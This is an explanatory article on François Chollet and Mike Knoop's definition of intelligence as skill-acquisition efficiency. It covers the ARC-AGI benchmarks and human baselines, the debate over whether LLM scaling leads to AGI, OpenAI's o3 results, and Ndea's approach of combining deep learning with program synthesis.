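# François Chollet and Mike Knoop on the limits of language models, scaling and measuring progress towards AGI

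## Intelligence as the efficiency of learning new skills, and the ARC test

François Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher who created Keras, an open-source library for building neural networks. After ten years at Google, he left to start an AI lab with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the automation company Zapier, as The Decoder reported in *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. Both argue that a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of its intelligence, and that to judge progress in AI, researchers should measure how efficiently a system learns things it was not prepared for. Chollet first made this argument in a 2019 paper, published with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1.

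Chollet and Knoop have founded two organisations, the ARC Prize and Ndea. The ARC Prize began in 2024 as a competition and became a non-profit foundation the next year, according to its own history. It builds the ARC-AGI tests and publishes scores on them. Both men sit on its board, and Greg Kamradt is its president. Ndea is a company with 15 staff, according to *Ndea*, a page on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator. It aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by merging deep learning with program synthesis, the automated search for programs that fit given examples. Chollet and Knoop therefore help to govern the body that sets the test while running a lab that gains if the test favours its method.

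Their argument is mostly about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values called parameters, that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Scaling means improving such a model by adding parameters, training data and computing power, without a new method. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test, describes scaling as the dominant approach to AGI from 2019 to 2024. In a talk that Knoop and Chollet (2024) published as *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop said that the belief that deep learning will scale to AGI assumes a definition of AGI based on a system's skill rather than its ability to learn skills.

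### How to buy skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, illustrates the distinction with chess. In the 1970s many people thought that chess required the whole range of human reasoning, so a machine would need that range to master it. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it was of any use beyond similar board games. Skill at chess does indicate broader abilities in people, because nobody is born knowing the game and a strong player must have learned it using abilities that also serve for other things. A chess program may have learned nothing if its engineers worked out how to play and wrote that into the code.

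Besides hard-coding the answer, developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, with training data. He describes a program that only stores past situations with the right response to each, and answers a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. Given unlimited examples, this program could master any video game while still only looking up stored answers. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its opening to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

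Such systems lack generalization, the ability to handle situations unlike those already met. Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalization, starting with local generalization, which handles new examples of a familiar task, as when a classifier sorts unseen pictures of cats and dogs. Broad generalization handles surprises across a whole field of activity, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization handles tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before, and in 2019 Chollet attributed it only to living things. He also requires the situation to be new to the system's developers, an important condition for testing because their foresight might otherwise explain the system's success.

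### The formula

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure takes three things into account: priors, experience and generalization difficulty. In symbols, for a system that has to reach a set level of skill:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ ( p × GD ÷ (P + E) ) ]

The scope is the set of tasks that are averaged over. For each task, θ is the skill level that counts as solving it, and ω is the value of solving it, which the evaluator has to choose. The sum Σ covers every course of training that would bring the system to that skill level, each weighted by its probability p, so a system that reaches the level only some of the time scores lower.

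The other three terms are amounts of information. Chollet takes them from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. S stands for the shortest program that solves the task.

Priors (P) are the share of S that the system contains before it starts the task. Knowledge irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing to P, however much of it there is.

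Experience (E) is the relevant information that the system receives in training, again as a share of S. Chollet calculates it by adding up how much a perfect learner in the system's position could learn from the new data at each step. Repeated material counts only until the system has learned it, so a slow learner, who has to hear everything several times, accumulates more experience than a quick one on the same course.

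Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of S that someone would still have to write if they already had the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. (Chollet's text describes it as the share "explained by" these two, but his equation gives the share left unexplained.) In his example, a learner sees that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", and it fails when −0.1 turns out to be "true". A longer program that stores both training points and gives each new point the label of the nearest one gets it right. If the shortest rule from training keeps working on new points, GD is zero, and success on the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence.

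This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms interact. Three systems learn one task to the same level, and each is certain to succeed. Both ω and θ are 1, and S is 1,000 bits long.

| System | P | E | GD | GD ÷ (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A and B start with the same 200 useful bits. A learns from 800 bits of relevant information, while B has to repeat the same material and takes in 2,800. They end up equally skilled, so A is three times as intelligent by this measure. C hardly has to learn anything, because its makers built in 900 of the 1,000 bits needed. This counts against C twice, because its priors are high and because the task is no longer difficult for it with at most 100 bits missing.

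Nobody can directly calculate the table's values for P, E or GD for a real system, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet speaks of optimising a "computable approximation" of the formula. He also recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, because measuring prior knowledge in full would be impractical. The formula is therefore a guide to what a fair test has to control, and no published AI score has been calculated from it.

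Another doubt, raised by a speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in dialogue form, is whether the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. The speaker likes the definition and grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet would probably share the doubt, since he disclaims any "one true" definition and offers his as a useful direction for research. He also leaves some things out on purpose. His formalism assumes that the system is trying to do well at the task and does not model why, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that it does not account for whether a system can set its own goals. ARC-AGI-3 is the first of the foundation's tests to cover goal-setting.

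### What would count as AGI

The founders apply the same idea to AGI, which *ARC-AGI-3* defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The best-known rival definition is a system that can automate most economically valuable work. ARC Prize calls that a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, because developers can add the required skills one by one with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

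It is a good reply if the question is what intelligence is. An employer, or a government worried about jobs, has a different question, for which it doesn't matter how a machine acquired its skill. Chollet accepted this in 2019, when he wrote that task performance is a perfectly appropriate measure if doing the task is all one wants. The difference between the two definitions now matters in practice. The foundation expects AI agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy, but in the same paper it denies that the systems behind them are close to AGI. Under the economic definition, that forecast would almost amount to saying that AGI is arriving. Much of the public disagreement over whether AGI is near is about which definition to use.

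A third family of definitions compares a system with a well-educated adult over a broad range of abilities. These comparisons can also give conflicting results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a system can outperform that adult on tasks that depend on knowledge and still score near the bottom on novel reasoning.

### The puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is Chollet's attempt to build a test that controls for the terms in the formula. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker is then given a new input grid and must construct the output grid, including working out its height and width. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and every cell of the output must be correct. The 2019 rules allowed three attempts, while the ARC Prize allows two.

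The rules include completing a symmetrical pattern, removing stray specks from a picture, sliding a red shape until it touches a blue one, continuing a diagonal line so that it bounces off an obstacle, and picking out the most common shape. No rule is meant to occur twice. People see pictures, but the underlying data are arrays of digits, so Knoop prefers to think of ARC as a programming test.

To keep priors equal, Chollet restricts the tasks to what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the basic notions that people have from birth or early childhood. These include the ideas that objects hold together, continue to exist when hidden, and act on other things by contact, and that some things pursue goals. Core knowledge also covers counting, comparing, adding and subtracting small quantities, and spatial notions such as lines, symmetries, insides and outsides. The tasks exclude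 language, learned symbols such as arrows, and concepts such as "cat".

This ties the test to human beings, which some researchers would call a defect. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose "universal intelligence" Chollet discusses, wanted one absolute scale for every possible mind. Chollet answers that a problem-solving method can be good only for some range of problems, because all methods do equally well when averaged over every conceivable problem (the No Free Lunch theorem). Human thinking is specialised too. People can find close to the shortest possible route through a handful of points, but when they have to find the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules. Any measure of intelligence therefore needs a scope, and Chollet chooses the human one because it is the only one that people can recognise and assess.

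That justifies a human frame of reference, but it does not show that the list of priors is right. Chollet names this among the test's weaknesses, since what humans know innately is an open question and ARC may not capture it well. He also set a rule in 2019 that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not be benchmarked on it. Testing an LLM trained on a large part of the internet seems to conflict with that rule, even if most of the training data has nothing to do with coloured grids.

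### The test sets and the human results

Secrecy is how the test keeps tasks new to developers. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, list 1,000 tasks in four sets:

- 400 public training tasks, on the easy side, which introduce the format and the core knowledge;
- 400 public evaluation tasks, which are harder and let researchers check their own systems;
- 100 semi-private tasks, for testing commercial models;
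- 100 private tasks, for systems that run offline in the competition.

The semi-private set dates from mid-2024. It exists because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the company's servers. The foundation has never published these puzzles but acknowledges that they could leak.

The foundation describes the puzzles as easy for humans, but how well that holds depends on who is tested and how their answers are scored. Two people tried the original private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) ran a study at New York University with 1,729 people recruited online. Each person got five of the public tasks and three attempts at each. On average, they solved 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the evaluation tasks. With two attempts, as in the ARC Prize, the evaluation figure was 60.2%. About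 a quarter of the participants in the evaluation part dropped out early, so the three-attempt average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how they would have done. One person in six solved none of the evaluation tasks they tried.

However, for 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one of the ten or so people who tried the task solved it. People can therefore solve nearly all the puzzles, though an ordinary person working alone fails many of them. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on a rival reasoning test, gives human success on ARC-AGI-1 as 98%, which is the level of a very good individual or of a group's best member. A machine that scored 65% would be about level with the average online participant and far behind the two original testers.

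### What an ARC score can show

The score is the percentage of tasks solved. In the formula's terms, this measures skill, which Chollet says is not intelligence. It can stand in for learning efficiency only because the test tries to control for everything else by giving about three examples per task, requiring only core knowledge, and using rules that no one could have practised. How well a score reflects learning efficiency depends on how well those controls worked for the system tested.

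They have held imperfectly. When ARC Prize (2024) announced that year's winners, Knoop listed the flaws. The private set was small and unchanged since 2019, and about 10,000 submissions had been scored on it, enough for entrants to start fitting their programs to it by trial and error. The sets also seemed to differ in difficulty. Worst, the entries to the first competition, in 2020, had together solved 49% of the private tasks by brute force, trying huge numbers of candidate programs until one fitted the examples. Knoop concluded that a large part of the test does little to measure general intelligence.

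Practice is the more serious problem now. Chollet wanted tasks that were hard to mass-produce, so that nobody could get a high score simply by training on more data. But a capable model can write new puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the ones that worked, millions of times over. *ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation believes this has happened with leading models, whether by accident or by design. It cites one example as evidence. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, working on a task given purely as digits, referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These labels match ARC's colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score depended on it.

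High scores on ARC-AGI-1 have therefore lost much of their meaning, and they are now common. *PotARCin* (2026) describes the test, which went unbeaten for years until OpenAI's o3 in late 2024, as nearly saturated. The paper examines whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related problems. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) also considers more than the answers, comparing the rules that three reasoning models inferred on similar puzzles with the concepts people use. A low score is easier to interpret. If a model has had far more training than any person could get and still fails puzzles that ordinary people solve, it lacks something those people have, though the score does not show what.

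Even with perfect controls, ARC would still be a few hundred grid puzzles. *Watson & Holmes* questions whether results on such narrow, abstract tasks carry over to reasoning in general, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sees a risk that the test measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet raised the point first, writing in 2019 that nobody had established the test's validity, meaning its power to predict performance elsewhere. He was optimistic because human scores on similar intelligence tests predict success at other mental work, but he called extending this to machines highly speculative and compared it with the hopes that researchers had once placed in chess. His caution was warranted, because the human correlation comes from people who did not train on millions of practice items. The foundation has responded by continuing to make new tests, each aimed at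 what current systems cannot do.

The meaning of "efficiency" has also shifted. Chollet's formula counts information and leaves out computing power, time and energy, which he mentions as possible additions. ARC Prize's charts, such as the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, plot scores against cost per task, and the foundation calls the relation between the two a key measure of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and takes this as support for the 2019 framework. The finding is useful, but it concerns money. A model trained on millions of similar puzzles might solve new ones very cheaply and so look efficient on the chart, but Chollet's formula would give it a lower score because of all that training.

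## The claim that scaling is not enough, and OpenAI's o3 result

When Chollet and Knoop launched the ARC Prize on 11 June 2024, leading LLMs solved about one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in twenty. The founders offered more than $1 million in prizes, the largest for the first team to reach 85% and publish its solution. On the same day Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, a podcast interview, questioned both men about why they thought LLMs would not lead to AGI. It is easy to confuse three claims in this debate:

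- larger pretrained models alone will not lead to AGI (pretraining is the first stage of training, in which an LLM learns to predict text);
- LLMs of any kind will not lead to AGI, however developers train or run them;
- AGI needs new ideas.

Chollet made the claim about pretraining without reservation, telling Patel he had been saying for years that scaling up deep learning would keep bringing gains but would not lead to AGI. He was less consistent about LLMs in general. He called them an "off-ramp on the path to AGI" and said an LLM is capable of only local generalization, because it is one big curve fitted to its training data. But he also expected any high-scoring ARC program to use LLMs in some way, and he had no objection to an LLM that wrote and ran code. He was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would score 80% within a year. When Patel asked whether such a score would put the field on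 track for AGI, Chollet answered "Quite possibly, yes", but he wanted the model to have had no training aimed at predicting the test.

Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI* quotes Knoop as saying, "Scale is not all you need. New ideas are needed." He told Patel that he expected ARC to take years to solve. About two weeks after ARC Prize launched, in Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, he conceded that existing architectures might be "within spitting distance" of doing most economically useful work, though he does not define AGI that way. He also said that the strongest empirical evidence for Chollet's definition of intelligence was probably that ARC had remained unsolved since 2019. This argument was risky because it made the case for the definition depend on how long one set of puzzles would remain unsolved.

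Chollet also told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said OpenAI had caused the leading labs to stop publishing their best research, and that the excitement over LLMs had drawn resources away from everything else. He remembered faster progress in 2015 and 2016, when far fewer people worked on AI but they explored more directions. His estimate of the delay is an impression, and he gave no calculation for it.

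### Fetching a program or writing a new one

Chollet argues that because an LLM has a fixed number of parameters, it cannot store all its training data and has to compress it into reusable pieces. He calls these pieces vector programs, small procedures encoded as patterns of numbers inside the network. Given a prompt, the model retrieves the stored program that fits and applies it to the input. It can solve a school problem about fractions this way, by finding the right template and filling in new numbers. But Chollet thinks it cannot combine pieces of several programs into one it has never stored, which every new ARC puzzle requires.

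His example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said that LLMs could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed with a shift of nine. A model that had learned the general procedure would handle a shift of nine as well as a shift of three.

Patel asked why this mattered if a model could see everything in training. Chollet replied that no training set can cover a world that changes every day. He accepted that memory alone could automate a great many jobs if their conditions stayed the same.

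The ARC scores were his main evidence. Four years of scaling had raised them only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, while brute-force search through simple programs had long since scored far higher. The solution to an ARC puzzle can be written as a short Python program, and LLMs have much more knowledge than any child who can solve the puzzles. He therefore argued that LLMs fail because the puzzles are unfamiliar.

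The best LLM-based entry at the time seemed to fit this account. Jack Cole had reached 35% with a small model trained on millions of generated ARC-like puzzles, then trained further on each puzzle during the test. Chollet said it would have scored 1–2% without this extra training. He concluded that ordinary LLMs fail because they are frozen when people use them and learn nothing from the problem they are given.

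Unfamiliarity may not fully explain the low scores. LLMs receive ARC's grids as digits, and Patel suspected that people would struggle with puzzles in that form too. Chollet answered that an LLM fine-tuned on some of the tasks can solve small variations of them, so it can evidently read the grids. A later experiment by anokas, described in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, supports Patel. Anokas enlarged puzzles by duplicating every row and column, which leaves the rule unchanged. OpenAI's o1-mini could solve one puzzle at its original size but consistently failed the enlarged copy. Novelty cannot explain that difference, so some of the low scores are probably due to LLMs having trouble reading large grids.

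Within a week of the launch, Ryan Greenblatt published *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), which raised a different difficulty. He had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle and checked them against the examples. The work took about six days. ARC Prize later recorded 43% for his method on the semi-private set, where GPT-4o alone scored 5%. The result supports Chollet's view that a plain LLM needs search, but it also shows how much a fairly simple search could improve an existing LLM's score. Greenblatt also disputed the idea of the frozen model, arguing that LLMs do some useful learning from the examples in a prompt.

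### What Patel and Chollet disagreed about

Patel's counter-arguments were mostly about degree. He said that people need years of drilling to learn mathematics, and nobody calls the result memorization. Larger models learn from fewer examples than smaller ones, which suggests that they generalize better. Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers after reading a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet assumed that Gemini was using a suitable template from its training data. This is possible, but if any success on new material can be attributed to an unseen template, only a test with secret puzzles, like ARC, can settle the question.

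Patel and Chollet came closest to the core of their disagreement when Patel described friends who expected AGI within a couple of years. These friends agreed that scaling alone was not enough, but thought it would be fairly straightforward to add test-time compute (computing power used while the model works on a problem) and reinforcement learning (here, rewarding the model for reasoning that ends in correct answers). Chollet's intuition was that this would be "the very hard and unobvious part", though he called it an empirical question.

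In September 2024, OpenAI released its o1 models, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a better chain of thought, a long series of intermediate steps, before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o1-preview scored 18% on the semi-private set, against 14% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about ten times faster. The post concluded that OpenAI had moved from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning", and was still fitting a curve to data. But it acknowledged that a model writing intermediate steps can combine pieces it has learned and so adapt to new problems, up to a point.

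By early December, Knoop was more impressed. When he announced the year's ARC Prize winners, he credited o1 with the biggest gain in generalization by a commercial model since GPT-2 in 2019, and wrote that progress towards AGI was "no longer stalled". He still thought new ideas were needed. ARC-AGI-1 had gone unsolved for five months despite a large prize, which he took as strong evidence that the solution did not yet exist.

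### The test of 20 December 2024

That same month OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, and ARC Prize presented the model's scores at the event. Chollet wrote the test report, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On the semi-private set, o3 scored 75.7% with six samples, or separate attempts, per puzzle, within the public leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit. It scored 87.5% with 1,024 samples per puzzle, which took about 172 times as much computing power.

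ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), which Knoop wrote the following month, compares these scores with those of the full version of o1. Tokens are the word fragments that an LLM reads and writes.

| System | Semi-private score | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o1, low setting | 20.5% | 7,000 |
| o1, high setting | 35% | 22,000 |
| o3, 6 samples | 75.7% | 335,000 |
| o3, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 57 million |

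The cost per puzzle is uncertain because OpenAI did not sell this version of o3, so ARC Prize has estimated it from the prices of other models. Its latest figures for the semi-private set are $26 in the smaller run and $4,560 in the larger one. Knoop's analysis gave $20 and $3,400. Chollet said a person would do a puzzle for about $5. Figures for the public puzzles vary even more. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted an original cost of $6,677 for all 400 in the smaller run. ARC Prize's table now lists ten times that amount, based on a price that ARC Prize no longer uses for the other runs.

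o3 scored 82.8% and 91.5% on those 400 public puzzles, well above the 60.2% average of the online participants in the New York University study. The puzzles had been on the internet for years, which may have helped the model somewhat.

OpenAI also said it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, which would be about 300 puzzles, but gave no further details. The rules allowed this, since the set exists to teach the format. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much difference the training made. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell returned to Chollet's own criteria, which were that a solver should need little training on the domain or on each task, and perhaps little computing power. o3 did badly on computing power, and there was too little information to judge it on training.

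### How the founders responded

Chollet called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and wrote that the model could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He denied that brute force explained the result. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results", he wrote, and he took this as proof that enlarging the models of 2019 to 2023 was not enough. In his view, o1 and o3 could recombine stored programs into a new one, which LLMs could not do.

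Chollet did not think o3 was AGI. It still failed some very easy puzzles, and it failed about 9% of the public set even in the larger run. Based on early tests, he thought o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with heavy computing, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. In a January 2025 statement reproduced by Willison, he added that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) but reveals little about how much of it a system has.

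In his analysis, Knoop described o3 as the first practical, general case of a computer "adapting to novel unseen problems". He thought the press had largely missed its importance. He also repeated that scaling up pure pretraining "is not the path", and judged that AI still lacked ideas it needed.

### Two guesses about the method

OpenAI had not published how o3 worked. Chollet said he was speculating when he suggested that it searches through many possible chains of thought, with a second model judging which are promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that looks ahead through possible moves in board games. If he was right, o3 did a version of what he had recommended to Patel, using deep learning to guide a search for programs, except that its programs were instructions in ordinary language. The difference mattered to him because a computer can run code and check whether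 it reproduces the examples, whereas a model has to judge instructions in words and may judge wrongly. He also believed that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had labelled. A few weeks later he and Knoop announced Ndea, their own attempt to combine deep learning with program synthesis.

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, disagreed in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). He saw no evidence that OpenAI had added search to the model. He thought the simplest explanation was that OpenAI had scaled up o1's reinforcement learning, perhaps with a larger base model. On this account, o3 answered each ARC puzzle many times, and the most common answer counted. Lambert noted that OpenAI employees also described o3 as just a model trained with reinforcement learning.

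The token counts fit his account quite well. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computing power went into more attempts of the same length. A search within each attempt is still possible, but it isn't needed to explain the counts.

Chollet's point about human labels soon looked weaker too. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning without human-labelled chains of thought. It scored 14% on ARC-AGI-1, nearly the same as DeepSeek's R1, which did use such labels. Knoop concluded that human labels are unnecessary where a computer can check the answers, and he expected a larger system of this kind to beat ARC-AGI-1 without them.

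### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 released in April 2025 was a different model, and ARC Prize now calls the earlier one o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of the differences. The new model could take images as input, had less test-time compute and was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, though its training data probably included some of them from the web.

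The released o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize left that run off its leaderboard. The model and its computing budget had both changed since o3-preview scored 75.7%, so nobody can tell how much of the fall to 53% came from the lack of ARC training. The 53% score was still far above GPT-4o's 5%, and o3 reached it without direct ARC training or o3-preview's computing budget.

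The released o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Ordinary people average 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025). The score is in line with Chollet's forecast, although his forecast was for o3-preview using a large amount of computing power. Later models have scored far higher.

### Did the goalposts move?

The dates contradict part of this charge. Chollet had told Patel in June that a program which beat ARC fairly would be a huge milestone but probably not AGI, and in December he said much the same about o3. He had also mentioned plans for ARC-AGI-2 in the June interview, and work on it had begun in 2022, so it was not a hasty replacement for a test that had been beaten.

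The charge is fairer when applied to what counts as an LLM. In September ARC Prize had described o1 as more curve fitting. In December Chollet wrote that "the o series of models", which includes o1, had fixed the central weakness of LLMs. OpenAI had not disclosed the method in the meantime, so mainly the scores had changed. This risks being circular, because if a model stops being a mere LLM once it does well on ARC, then no LLM can ever do well on ARC.

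The founders reply that o3 departed from pure scaling, and they are right as far as pretraining goes. Years of larger models and more data had brought the score to 5%, and most of the later gain came with reinforcement learning and test-time compute. So o3's result did not undermine the claim that larger pretrained models alone will not be enough. But the optimists Patel had described accepted that claim too. They disputed how hard the missing part would be, and on ARC-AGI-1 they were nearer the truth, because OpenAI had a working system six months after Chollet called it very hard.

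The o3 result weakened the stronger claim that no kind of LLM will suffice. If Lambert was right, o3 was an LLM with more training and many attempts, and it did what Chollet had said such models could not do. Even if Chollet was right about the search, an LLM still wrote every step of the reasoning. He can still hold that LLMs will fall short of AGI, since one puzzle test could never settle that. But he can no longer use ARC-AGI-1 scores to show that LLMs cannot adapt to anything new, and Knoop can no longer argue from how long the test went unbeaten. Chollet's remark about OpenAI also looks worse now that the company he accused of delaying AGI has produced what he called a breakthrough.

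It is harder to say what would count against the claim that AGI needs new ideas. While ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved, that counted as evidence that new ideas were missing, and when o3 did well on it, o3 counted as the new idea. In 2025, after every major lab's reasoning models had failed ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* said "very confidently" that new ideas were still needed. The claim is more informative if someone names the missing idea in advance, as Chollet did in June 2024 when he told Patel that the way forward was to use deep learning to guide a search for programs.

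## Ndea's strategy of combining deep learning with program synthesis

Chollet and Knoop set out their approach in detail in October 2024, about three months before they announced Ndea. They started from their view that an LLM retrieves stored programs and cannot write new ones. In their talk, they compared a system that merely has skills to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and an intelligent system to a road-building company, which can connect any two places as needed. Program synthesis appeals to them because it produces a new program for each problem.

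### Two kinds of abstraction

In the talk, Chollet described abstraction as comparing things and dropping the details that don't matter. He said there are exactly two ways to do it. "Value-centric" abstraction measures how similar things are on a continuous scale, and it underlies perception, intuition and pattern recognition. "Program-centric" abstraction checks whether two structures match exactly. Programmers use it when they notice that two pieces of code do the same job and replace both with one general function.

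Chollet argued that transformers, the neural networks behind LLMs, are very good at the first kind of thinking and poorly suited to the second. People combine the two, as when a chess player uses intuition to choose which moves are worth calculating, then works through a few lines of play step by step. Chollet wanted machines to do the same, with a neural network guiding the search and an exact procedure doing the reasoning. He gave no proof that all thinking reduces to these two kinds, so the scheme is best read as a guide to designing systems.

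### How the search works

Program synthesis begins with a language of small operations, such as "mirror left to right" or "rotate by half a turn". The system chains these operations into candidate programs, runs each program on the examples, and discards any that give a wrong output.

Suppose the first example turns the row 1 2 3 into 3 2 1. Both the mirror and the half-turn fit. In the second example, a square with 1 2 above 3 4 becomes one with 2 1 above 4 3. The half-turn would give 4 3 above 2 1, so only the mirror fits both examples, and the system applies it to the new input. Two examples were enough here, whereas a neural network trained from scratch would need a great many. If several programs fit all the examples, the system has to choose one, commonly the shortest.

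The search is difficult because the number of candidate programs multiplies with every added step. The table shows this growth for an invented language of 20 blocks. The third column assumes that a neural network uses the examples to rank the blocks at each step, and that the search tries only the top three. The last column assumes that the right block is among those three 90% of the time.

| Steps in the program | Candidates using all 20 blocks | Candidates using the top 3 | Chance that the top 3 include the right program |
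|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 90% |
| 2 | 400 | 9 | 81% |
| 4 | 160,000 | 81 | 66% |
| 6 | 64 million | 729 | 53% |

With six steps, the network cuts the work by a factor of almost 90,000, but the search now misses the right program nearly half the time. The work also still grows exponentially with the number of steps, though more slowly. The problem is worse in real languages, because many blocks also need a colour, a position or a distance.

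If a search uses the ranking only to decide the order in which it tries candidates, a poor guess delays the right program without ruling it out. DeepSynth, a tool described on Ecosyste.ms, uses a model to assign a probability to each rule of the language, then uses these probabilities to guide the search. The general idea is older than Ndea. In 2018, Microsoft Research researchers presented a combination of neural networks and symbolic search, described in *Neural-Guided Deductive Search*.

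Chollet's analogy was a map of the Paris metro. Finding a route from a list of stations and connections takes a search, but a map shows roughly which way to go. He proposed training neural networks to draw such maps for ARC, either of the possible grids or of the possible programs. He also suggested using a neural network for perception, to break a scene into objects that the program search can work with.

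### Greenblatt's experiment

*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes how Ryan Greenblatt used GPT-4o in June 2024 to guide a search through Python programs. GPT-4o received each puzzle as an image and as text, often with lists of the connected shapes and of the cells that changed colour. The prompt also included handwritten examples of working out a rule and then coding it. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs per puzzle. For most puzzles, Greenblatt then took the 12 most promising programs that had failed, showed GPT-4o their outputs, and had it write about 3,000 corrected versions. He submitted the three most common answers among the programs that got every example right.

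This approach solved 50% of 100 randomly chosen puzzles from the public evaluation set, with a standard error of five percentage points. Without revision, the first round of programs would have solved 37%. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without revision would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle with his best prompt and 1.5 million with his simplest.

More sampling also helped, but each doubling of the number of programs added only about three percentage points. Greenblatt calculated that reaching 70% would take around two million programs per puzzle. In the October talk, Knoop said that beating ARC this way would take more than 100 million. He pointed out that people solving a puzzle see a couple of possible solutions and check them in their heads.

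Greenblatt at first claimed a record, but qualified the claim when readers pointed out that an earlier program had done about as well on the public puzzles. ARC Prize later reported that his method scored 43% on unpublished puzzles, the best score on its public leaderboard at the time. Because those puzzles were unpublished, leaked answers probably explain little of the result.

Both sides could cite the result as support for their view. Greenblatt argued that solving half the puzzles requires some learning on the spot, and that choosing one program from a few thousand isn't enough to count as that learning. He concluded that GPT-4o must have learned something from the examples in its prompt, contrary to what Chollet had said about LLMs. He expected scaling to solve ARC and many other tests, given suitable tools and prompts.

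Chollet replied, in remarks quoted under Greenblatt's post, that anyone who generates many programs, runs them and keeps those that work is doing program synthesis. On this view, the LLM's intuition guided the search, and the Python interpreter checked the programs exactly. Another commenter objected that if adding an interpreter is enough to make a system a hybrid, the claim that AI needs hybrids has little content, because human software engineers also work much better with one. A defender of Chollet answered that the claim could still be proved false if an LLM scored highly when prompted with the puzzles and asked only for the solutions.

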